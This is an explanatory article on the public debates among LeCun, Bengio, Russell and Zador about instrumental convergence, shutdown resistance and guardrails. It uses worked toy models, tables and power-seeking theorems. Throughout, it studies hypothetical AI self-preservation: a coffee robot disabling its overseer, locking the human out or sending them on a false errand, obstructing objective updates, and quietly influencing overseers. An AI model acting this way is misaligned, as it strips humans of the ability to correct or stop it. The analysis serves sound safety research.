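# The public debates between Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio on AI guardrails and instrumental goals

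## Who was arguing, and about what?

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI. Since 2019, LeCun and Bengio have publicly disagreed about whether a very capable machine that is given a goal will come to resist the people who built it, and whether those people can build in safeguards to prevent this. LeCun thinks competent engineers can design machines that avoid the danger. Bengio, who was somewhere between the two camps in 2019, now considers it one of the gravest problems in the field.

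In September 2019, *Scientific American* published "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short opinion piece by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that a machine can be highly intelligent without having that drive. LeCun posted a link on Facebook, where a commenter named Elliot Olds complained that LeCun had never addressed the main argument on the other side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell restated that argument in its bluntest form, and Bengio asked LeCun for a reply. The thread that followed ran to several thousand words, and Ben Pace posted a transcript on the forum LessWrong, titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The main adversaries are LeCun and Russell. Bengio mostly asks questions and sums up, leaning a little towards Russell.

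### The participants

In 2019, LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. Russell took one of his examples of a badly chosen goal in the thread from Facebook's feed. LeCun left the company, by then renamed Meta, at the end of 2025. He had spent twelve years there, five as founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR, and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) and still a professor at New York University, according to his World Economic Forum profile, *Yann LeCun*. Forlini (2026) observed in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three Turing laureates without deep worries about AI's risks.

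Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, which he led as scientific director at the time of the thread. On 3 June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI meant to be safe by design. LawZero (2025) named him its president and scientific director, and he planned to step down as Mila's scientific director to focus on it, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. By January 2026 Fortune (2026) described him as one of the AI industry's most alarmed voices, which he had not been at the time of the Facebook thread, and said he worried most about self-preservation and deception in very capable systems.

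Russell has taught computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, since 1986 and wrote, with Peter Norvig, the standard university textbook on AI. In the thread, he argued that the way textbooks, including his own, teach people to build AI is a mistake. Zador works at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, where he studies how brain circuits produce behaviour. In his view, evolution gave certain animals a desire to dominate, and engineers have no reason to copy it.

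### The vocabulary

An *objective function* is the quantity that designers have a system maximise or minimise. A satnav, for example, might minimise driving time. Engineers often call a quantity to be minimised a cost.

An *instrumental subgoal* is a goal that a system pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal. For example, a driver on the way to a wedding stops for petrol only in order to get there. In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio calls such goals stepping stones. The term doesn't imply bad behaviour. LeCun used it in the thread for good behaviour, saying that a law against theft gives people the subgoal of not stealing because they want to avoid prison.

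*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same few subgoals. A surgeon and a burglar have different goals, but both need to stay alive and both can use more money. For a machine, the equivalents are staying switched on and gaining resources. Olds's example in the thread was an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It can't earn if it is shut down, so it has a reason to prevent that, and more power would let it earn faster.

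Words like "pursue" and "resist" are misleading here because they suggest that the machine has feelings. In his essay, Bengio calls them shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight. A system trained by trial and error behaves as if it wanted whatever the training rewarded, and that description is good enough to predict what it will do. Russell made the same point in 2019. His argument does not assume that machines have hatred, a lust for power or a survival instinct, so observing that they lack these things does not refute it.

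*Value misalignment* is a gap between the objective a system pursues and what people want from it. For example, call-centre managers who want satisfied customers but pay staff by the number of calls they finish get staff who hang up on difficult customers. Such misalignment does harm even without a subgoal of survival, which a machine can develop from an order as harmless as "fetch the coffee". Russell worries about a capable machine that has both a reason to protect itself and an objective that leaves out something people care about, such as not being hurt.

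A *guardrail* is a device meant to stop an AI from taking harmful actions. The debaters have used the word, and the older term "safeguard", for three different devices. The difference is important, and an example with numbers helps explain it. Suppose a town wants less traffic outside its school. The route past the school takes 20 minutes, and the route that avoids it takes 28.

- Engineers can add a *term* to the satnav's cost, say 5 minutes for passing a school. The fast route now costs 25 and still wins. Only a penalty above 8 minutes changes the choice.
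- They can impose a *constraint*: no route past the school, however much time it saves.
- They can leave the satnav as it is and have a *separate checking system* inspect every route and reject any that passes the school.

Each device can fail in a different way. A term in the objective fails if a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs it. A constraint can't be outweighed, but it covers only what its writers thought to forbid. A checker protects the school only if it recognises the school and the satnav can't bypass the checker.

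LeCun and Bengio both want guardrails, but they usually mean different things by the word. In 2019 LeCun spoke mainly of safeguard terms in the objective. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he wrote that a system "must abide by the safety guardrail constraints". Bengio tends to mean a checker. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposed using AIs without goals of their own as monitors and guardrails for agentic AIs, which choose actions in the world to bring something about.

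### Where the argument came from

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the reasoning first. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, argued that an AI with harmless goals can still do harm. Its opening example was a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, Omohundro argued, the robot will resist being turned off and will try to acquire resources, because it can't win games while it is off and can win more of them with more computing power. He called such tendencies "drives". He was describing what happens when designers do nothing to prevent them, and he wrote the paper to persuade designers to take precautions.

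The name "instrumental convergence" came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can't count on a clever enough machine to settle on decent goals by itself. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that a wide range of final goals favours the same intermediate steps, so we can predict something about a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both ideas to a large audience. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes Bostrom as humble about what a superintelligence would want, but not at all humble about how it would pursue its goals.

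Russell gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article on Elon Musk and the fear of AI. LeCun had told the BBC that there would be no Terminator scenarios, because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation. Russell called this "simply and mathematically false". He said that a robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so any goal gives it a reason to preserve its own existence. He added that people had explained this to LeCun in very simple terms.

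Russell's claim was broader than the earlier ones. Bostrom had referred to a wide range of goals and Omohundro to systems that weren't carefully designed, but Russell said any goal and didn't mention design. Two and a half years later, LeCun pasted the passage into the Facebook thread, describing it as "the juicy bit" where Russell calls him stupid. The passage is rude, but it doesn't use that word. LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

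### Three questions in one

With that reply LeCun changed the subject, probably without meaning to. Russell had made a claim about machines that lack safeguards. LeCun answered with a claim about the people who build them. Much of the later debate slides in the same way between three questions that need separate answers:

- Would dangerous subgoals arise in a capable machine without safeguards?
- Would safeguards work?
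- Would people install them in time?

LeCun's favourite comparison in the thread was to cars. He wrote that Russell's warning is like saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but why would anyone leave out the brakes? He grants that a car without brakes is lethal and assumes that brakes work. He disputes only that anyone would be foolish enough to omit them. Russell could agree about cars and still ask whether anyone has invented the brakes for a machine more capable than its makers.

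Different evidence bears on each question. A mathematical model can show that a subgoal of self-preservation follows from a stated objective, as Russell's did for his coffee robot, but it can't show whether engineers will manage to write down everything people care about. Whether companies will wait until they have is a matter of money and politics. Richard Mallah, another commenter in the thread, noted the strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about timing. LeCun expected people to correct a machine's objective as faults showed up, while Bengio feared that more powerful systems would leave little warning.

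Bengio came closest to separating the questions. In his summary of the thread, he wrote that the dispute was about whether people can handle value misalignment. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. He added his own worry that even if a fix exists, nothing guarantees that everyone with the power to release a dangerous AI will apply the fix.

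A little arithmetic shows how much this addition matters. Let *a* be the probability that dangerous subgoals arise without safeguards, *i* the probability that the builders install safeguards, and *w* the probability that installed safeguards work. If a machine with dangerous subgoals and no working safeguard means trouble, then

chance of trouble = *a* × (1 − *i* × *w*).

If Russell is right about the subgoals, *a* = 1, and if we read Bengio's 99.9% as the reliability of the safeguards, *w* = 0.999. The chance of trouble is then 0.1% if every builder installs them. If one builder in a hundred does not (an invented figure), the chance rises to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from that builder. Real cases would be messier, since a developer in a hurry probably also installs worse safeguards. Even certainty that safeguards work would answer only part of Bengio's question, because some builders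 may not install them, and a proof that subgoals arise would establish only *a*.

### Timeline of the exchanges

- **September 2019:** *Scientific American* publishes LeCun and Zador's article, and LeCun, Russell, Zador and Bengio argue about it on Facebook.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Bengio and Russell sign.
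- **April 2023:** LeCun opposes the pause in a public conversation with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, preserved as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.
- **22 June 2023:** Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debate LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat, an event that Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) accompanied with interviews of all four.
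- **February 2026:** Bengio speaks at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi about AI without goals, and LeCun replies in a public post.
- **11 September 2026:** Bengio publishes his essay on that year's incidents of AI agents misbehaving.
- **1 October 2026:** *Fortune* publishes Forlini's interview with LeCun, which covers the same incidents.
- **24 November 2026:** CBS News publishes "We're racing towards huge dangers", a profile of Bengio.

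## Would a machine resist being switched off without being given a survival instinct?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in *Scientific American* on 26 September 2019, LeCun and Zador argued that a machine would not resist being switched off unless it was given a survival instinct. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, a definition that doesn't determine what the goal is. In animals, the goal came from natural selection, which built a survival instinct into even the simplest nervous systems. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, LeCun and Zador concluded that these systems' intelligence could serve whatever goals people chose.

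LeCun and Zador cited other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans live mostly alone and don't seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over females. LeCun and Zador took this as a sign that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They thought people associate intelligence with dominance because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence was the key to social dominance.

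This is a good argument against one way a machine could become dangerous, but it doesn't rule out others. A machine might resist being switched off without an evolved survival instinct, just as aeroplanes fly without having evolved wings as birds did. The article's own definition of intelligence also allows for this objection, since a machine that is good at finding means to a goal may find that staying switched on is one of them.

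### Russell's coffee robot

Olds objected to LeCun that a smart agent with a goal will resist shutdown "unless we do something special to counteract this". Russell then gave an example too simple to contain a hidden survival instinct. It was a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of choice in which actions lead to new states with known probabilities and rewards. In the example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

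Russell gave no numbers, but they are easy to supply. Let a delivered coffee be worth 1. Let *p* be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers, and let *c* be what it costs the robot to disable the human, measured in coffees. The robot has two choices:

- If it leaves the human alone, the coffee arrives with probability 1 − *p*, so this choice is worth 1 − *p*.
- If it disables the human first, the coffee is certain to arrive, and this choice is worth 1 − *c*.

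Disabling the human is therefore optimal whenever *p* is greater than *c*. In Russell's version, pressing the button carries no penalty, so *c* = 0. If *p* = 0.01, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1. Pressing it is still optimal if *p* is one in a million, because the optimal choice is the one with the higher value, however small the margin.

This model includes no penalty for being off. The robot earns nothing while it is off, so it avoids shutdown only to earn the reward for fetching the coffee.

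The robot's best choice also depends on how much value it loses by pressing the button. Suppose pressing it delays the coffee by a minute, and the designers made a late coffee worth only 0.98. Pressing the button then loses 0.02 to remove a risk worth 0.01, so the optimal choice is to leave the human alone. A machine whose only goal was to switch itself off would have no reason to resist. So Russell was right about the robot he described, but his 2017 remark that any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself was too strong.

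### Zador's objections

Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful takes a considerable risk by attacking people, because they will retaliate. People might also build "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots, solely to stop other robots from killing humans.

In the model, retaliation raises *c*. If it stops the robot 30% of the time, disabling the human is worth only 0.70:

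| Situation | *p* | *c* | Leave the human alone | Disable the human | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's free button | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Disable |
| Retaliation is likely | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.70 | Leave alone |
| Retaliation is likely, and so is shutdown | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Disable |

The second row supports Zador. The third row shows a weakness in relying on retaliation. The threat deters the robot while shutdown is unlikely, but not once people are determined to switch it off, which is when they most need the switch to work. Retaliation also deters less as the robot gets better at surviving it. Russell called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying" and joked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve.

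Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot would have endless ways to protect itself without killing all humans, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. He concluded that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are probably "close to a set of measure 0", meaning a negligible share of all possible scenarios.

The force field adds a third choice to the model, with its own cost *f*. The robot's optimal choice now depends on which of *p*, *c* and *f* is smallest. If *f* is lower than *c*, the cost of violence, the human comes to no harm, as Zador said. But the robot still defeats the off switch if either *c* or *f* is below *p*. Zador's alternatives therefore make killing less likely but resistance more likely, because each one is another method whose cost might be below *p*.

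This is why Russell counted the force field as part of the problem, replying that a robot nobody can ever switch off is "one of the things we are trying to avoid". People need an off switch in case they have given the machine the wrong objective. A robot that shielded itself without hurting anyone could still flood the kitchen while filling the kettle, and nobody could stop it. Russell had already complained in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) about people who propose to switch such machines off "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

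Russell also accused Zador of denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador replied that the problem was more like finding two numbers, X and Y, that add up to 4. He compared the killer robot to the answer X = 642, Y = −638, which is correct but not "particularly natural or likely or good". He thought killing comes to mind because humans so often resort to it, while most of the natural world does not.

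How reassuring this is depends on how the machine finds its solutions. A machine that imitates people would probably choose familiar ones, but one that searches for the highest score ignores how odd a solution looks unless oddness lowers the score. Russell's MDP also has only one best answer, unlike Zador's sum.

Neither man refuted the other, because Russell had proved a claim about the MDP he defined, while Zador was disputing how closely the real world resembles it. No real-world evidence could overturn the proof, but whether a real household robot would resist being switched off depends on its values of *p*, *c* and *f*, and on whether it works by maximising a score at all. The thread offers almost no evidence about any of these.

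### Does the motive end with the task?

LeCun first replied to Russell that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, so you can turn it off then. This is correct in the toy MDP, because after the delivery the robot earns no more reward whether it is on or off, and therefore has no reason to prefer either. That limits Russell's argument, and designers could use this limit by giving machines only short tasks that end.

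But it doesn't help before the delivery, which is the period Russell was describing. That is also when someone who sees the robot going wrong would try to switch it off.

Many useful jobs also last a long time. Suppose the robot's job is to bring a coffee every morning for a year, and each morning there is a 1% chance that the human switches it off for good. The robot can expect to deliver about 96 coffees if it leaves the human alone, but 365 if it disables the human on the first morning. Disabling the human is therefore optimal if the penalty for doing so is less than about 269 coffees, whereas for a single coffee the penalty had to be less than a hundredth of a coffee.

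Olds's stock-market AI would never finish, because it could always make more money. LeCun partly conceded this in his next point, saying that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. For long-running goals, then, he was relying on safeguards rather than on the motive ending.

Even a robot told to fetch a single coffee can still have a small reason to avoid being switched off afterwards if it isn't sure that it succeeded. If it is 99% sure the cup arrived, staying on to check and, if necessary, fetch another could raise its chance of success by up to one percentage point.

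Nobody in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* answered LeCun on this point. Russell's next comment dealt mainly with Zador's objections, and Bengio left the point out of his summary.

### What do orangutans show?

LeCun also claimed that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He asked how else one could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate. Nobody in the thread answered this either.

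In Russell's model, a subgoal is worth exactly what it adds to the main goal, so it can be weak or strong. For the coffee robot, staying on was worth a hundredth of a cup when the task was one coffee and 269 cups when it was a year of coffees. LeCun does have a point about persistence. The robot loses its reason to stay on when the reward ends, whereas an animal with a built-in fear of death is still afraid when its work is done.

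The orangutans are poor evidence that subgoals are weak. They would be good evidence if dominating others would have helped them and they still hadn't tried it. An animal that lives alone may have less to gain from dominating its neighbours than it could lose in a fight, so in the model's terms, *c* may be greater than *p*. Orangutans also aren't entirely peaceful. LeCun and Zador write that competing males occasionally fight over females.

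LeCun's claim is also in tension with his own example of the law against theft, which works by giving people a subgoal. If subgoals are strong enough for a society to rely on, they may be strong enough to affect a machine's behavior. He could reply that this indirect control works badly on humans. That was his reason for thinking that machines will be much easier to control, since engineers can edit their built-in objectives.

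The AI researcher Alex Turner at first made fun of the orangutan argument. When another reader asked what was wrong with it, he decided that a similar argument was stronger. Orangutans show that a fairly intelligent creature need not seek power. Since designers will be trying to build machines that don't seek power, Turner asked why those machines should be expected to turn out like humans rather than orangutans. He still thought LeCun had claimed too much, because orangutans might behave differently if they were far more capable, and engineers might find that kind of mind hard to reproduce.

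### How often would resisting be optimal?

Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove that instrumental convergence is real. The Facebook thread appeared before he finished. When LessWrong's users later reviewed the best posts of that year, he argued against including the transcript. He found the debate very confused and doubted that it had changed anyone's mind significantly.

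He thought the debaters should have specified an environment, stated their beliefs about what objective the machine would have, and then asked how likely seeking power was to be optimal. Russell had given one objective for which disabling a human is optimal, and Zador had guessed that killing everyone is almost never optimal, but neither had a way to measure how common such objectives are.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, first released in 2019 and published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Turner, Smith and colleagues worked out a way to count the reward functions that make an action optimal. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total. They kept the environment of a Markov decision process (MDP) fixed, removed the rewards, and asked which actions would be optimal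 under different reward functions.

Suppose a robot must end up in one of four states forever: switched off, in the kitchen, in the hall or in the garden. Only its long-run reward matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on. If the robot could stay on in 99 places instead of three, switching off would be optimal in only one assignment out of a hundred.

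Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind. If one action leads to every state another does, apart from the labels on the states, and to other states as well, then the first is optimal for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the action with more options as favour the other. The results for long-run rewards apply to shutdown because an agent that is off for good cannot reach any other state.

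The best example in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is the video game Pac-Man without its scoring system. If the player turns left, a ghost kills it and the game ends permanently. If it goes another way, it can still reach thousands of different outcomes. So for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should avoid dying immediately, although most of them are nothing like the real game's scoring system.

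"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. The link between power and optimal behaviour isn't true by definition, because the paper gives an example of a small environment where the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

The theorem supports Olds and Russell on shutdown specifically. In a wide class of environments, most reward functions make staying on optimal, even without a survival instinct. Zador's estimate of "almost never" may hold for killing, but it can't be extended to resisting shutdown.

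The theorem is much less informative about violence. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which was LeCun's point: a robot's goals are not chosen at random.

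### Does the theorem apply to trained systems?

The theorem covers agents that choose perfectly in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. Real systems rarely meet those conditions, and Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli then dropped the requirement of perfect choice in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found that a decision-maker only needs to be retargetable to tend to seek power, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems, predicting that they will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

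Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to how the states are counted. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. In the card example, replacing "switched off" with nine dream states would give twelve states in total, and the highest card would land in Dreamland three times out of four. By the same theorem, most agents would then choose Dreamland.

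Thorstad sees two possible replies, both awkward for Turner. One is to accept the prediction, but then designers could remove the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. The other is that a sophisticated agent would treat all the dream states as much the same as being off, in which case the number of states would not be a good guide to what the agent would do.

The second reply is more convincing. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee will find none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. The reply weakens Turner's argument more than Russell's, which starts from a particular goal and does not depend on counting states.

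Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by shuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would be a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one, because people don't get their values at random from their upbringing. Machines don't get their goals at random from training either, so a reasonably well-trained machine may have goals that favour shutdown, even if most shuffled versions of those goals would not. How much this helps depends on how good the training is.

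An agent also doesn't always do what would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law. Such values would raise *c* in the coffee model.

Turner is now one of the sharper critics of his own theorem. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that a system trained with rewards need not care about reward. During training, the reward controls how strongly the software adjusts the network after each action. A network trained this way to fetch pizza might just keep fetching pizza. It would be what Turner calls a reward optimiser only if it chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. In a footnote added later to the theorem paper, Turner and his colleagues noted that it assumes reward functions describe a trained agent's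 goals, which is sometimes roughly true and sometimes not.

Turner's essay covers less than its title suggests. In September 2023 Turner added a note that it addresses *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly, without having it plan using a model of the world. The argument therefore doesn't cover a machine that plans its actions to meet an explicit objective, which is the kind LeCun wants to build. According to the LessWrong post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer known as Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reward-based training methods.

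By 2024 Turner had gone further. His essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is mainly about a different worry, that AI systems will secretly scheme against their makers, but it criticizes the same habit of counting possibilities. It quotes a comparison by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which a network is trained on some four-digit additions. Vastly more functions fit those examples and fail on new sums than fit them and get new sums right. Judging by the count, the network should fail on new sums, yet real networks learn to add. In a footnote, Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names his two papers on seeking power. He says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems.

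LeCun had said something similar near the end of the 2019 thread. Russell had argued that the worry about subgoals applies to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which in his view described nearly all AI at the time. He added that people can see the problem without knowing how future systems will optimise better. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said that engineers train a system in advance to optimise an objective, and that it then carries out its task without regard to that objective, so it cannot spontaneously depart from what it learned.

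Turner's later view supports LeCun about many trained systems but does not refute Russell's conditional claim. The 2024 essay explicitly excludes systems deliberately trained to be agentic. In the comments, a reader asked about training powerful AIs for a very long time on the outcomes they achieve, until they learn to pursue specific outcomes in many circumstances. Turner replied that training for agency might well produce agency, and he agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though he did not think it would obviously end in disaster.

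## Can safeguards written into the objective prevent it?

LeCun's main answer to Russell was that designers could easily avoid the dangerous behaviour with "simple terms in the objective". If those terms failed, he added, designers could write new ones when a machine misbehaved in a way nobody had foreseen. People could also physically attack the machine, or build a second one whose only purpose was to disable it.

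His comparison with cars built without brakes doesn't quite fit such terms, because brakes are a separate device that stops the car however badly the driver wants to arrive. A term in the objective is more like a speeding fine, which the driver can weigh against the time saved.

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, largely agreed with LeCun. She thought it would be odd to build a coffee robot capable of killing people without giving it priorities that put human life above coffee. Richard Mallah replied that Russell wanted such priorities too, but that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective function.

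### What a penalty can and can't do

We can check both claims with the coffee robot. As before, *p* is the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers, and *c* is the value the robot loses by disabling the human, measured in coffees. Now the designers subtract a penalty *L* whenever the robot disables the human. Disabling the human is then worth 1 − *c* − *L*, and leaving the human alone is still worth 1 − *p*. The robot gains nothing by disabling the human once *L* is at least *p* − *c*.

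This helps LeCun's argument, because the designers don't need to know *p* or *c*. A probability can't be greater than 1, so a penalty of one coffee is always enough for a robot that fetches one coffee. For the robot that fetches coffee every morning for a year, 365 coffees is enough, and the designers could set the penalty at a million.

But the penalty applies only to the action the designers thought of. Suppose the robot could also lock the human out of the kitchen, at a cost *d*. That is worth 1 − *d*, which beats leaving the human alone whenever *p* is greater than *d*. Here are the values when *p* = 0.01, *c* = 0 and each penalty is one coffee:

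| Action | No penalties | Penalty for disabling | Penalties for disabling and locking out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Disable the human | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lock the human out | 0.998 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| Send the human on a false errand | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Optimal choice | Disable | Lock out | False errand |

The penalties make the robot less dangerous. Sending the human on a false errand is much better than killing them, and LeCun could fairly count that as progress. But the human doesn't get to use the off switch in any column. The robot leaves the human alone only if the designers have penalised every action that costs less than *p*. If there are 20 such actions and the designers have an independent 95% chance of thinking of each one, they have a 36% chance of thinking of them all.

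The designers could instead try to penalise the robot for anything that makes a successful shutdown less likely. That would cover all three tricks, but it would also penalise walking quickly, since a robot that delivers sooner gives the human less time to switch it off. The designers would again have to write a list, this time of acceptable ways to avoid shutdown.

Another idea is to reward the robot for being shut down. If the reward is the same as for fetching the coffee, the robot has no reason to prevent a shutdown. But if fetching the coffee takes any effort, it does better by getting itself switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work on this approach, which found that at best the robot is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

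*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the general pattern, in which the AI's best remaining plan is a close neighbour of the one its programmers have just ruled out. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. When it starts planning to give people heroin, they add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise all the drugs on the prohibited list, and it looks for a new drug that isn't on the list. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

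Arbital also explains that this shouldn't happen in noughts and crosses, where there are only nine squares, so a programmer can forbid the centre one and check that no other serves the same purpose. The problem arises when a machine searches more possibilities than anyone can check and its designers can't state exactly what they value.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that people would probably never build a system that maximises something subject to a few improvised penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". LeCun was similarly confident that nobody would be so stupid, but he thought sensible people would add the penalties, whereas Christiano thought they would abandon the whole design.

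### Could designers add the missing terms later?

LeCun did not claim that anyone could list every safeguard in advance. He said designers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to include a way of adding terms to the objective. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a mathematical model of a robot whose objective includes only some of the things its owner cares about. In one example, a system recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into its objective. The true value is the sum of all four quantities. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more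 than 100.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, so it raises them at the expense of the other two. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, and everyone is pleased. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

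Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a more general version of this result, which is close to Russell's point. If trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile and the neglected quantities can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective for long enough does unlimited harm.

They also proved a result that helps LeCun's case. The owner can guarantee improvement by checking the results at regular intervals and either switching the robot off or giving it a new objective made up of whatever matters most at that point. This works as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between checks. The amount of change depends on the robot's speed multiplied by the time between checks, so if the robot works ten times as fast, the owner must check it ten times as often.

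The result also requires that the robot doesn't obstruct the updates, but the coffee robot has the same incentive to obstruct them as it has to avoid being switched off. If a human changes its objective from coffee to tea while it is on its way, it will fail to bring coffee, just as it would if it were switched off. The calculation is therefore the same if *p* is the probability that somebody rewrites the objective.

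LeCun argued that machines would be much easier to control than people because "we can physically modify their firmware". That is an advantage, but only while the machine leaves its firmware accessible. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) had pointed out that a robot might withhold information from its designers if it predicted that they would otherwise change its reward.

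Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends this argument to machines with benevolent goals. Killing everyone would defeat the goal of human welfare, but quietly influencing the few people who can override the machine might not. Clark assumes that the machine treats its goal as settled and places no value on being corrected, and acknowledges that how many real systems fit this description is disputed. Even where the incentive exists, it may be too weak to change what a machine does.

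### Physical limits and a police machine

LeCun argued that physical limits would offer protection if the terms failed. His fullest statement of this argument appears in *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, a copy of the thread on the French website Parlons Futur. He argued that heat limits how much computing power can fit in a given volume, and that energy and the speed of light limit communication. A smarter machine must therefore be larger and use more power, which makes it easier to attack.

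When a commenter objected that nobody could predict the behaviour of something far more intelligent than humans, LeCun answered that a virus can kill a person without being able to predict that person's behaviour.

He was right that intelligence doesn't make anything invulnerable. But the limits he cited apply to each unit of volume, and a machine could run in many buildings at once. Omohundro expected the chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives* to copy itself onto other computers. The virus example also offers little reassurance to people who want control, because a virus kills without anyone deciding that it should. It is equally an example of how something less intelligent than humans could kill them.

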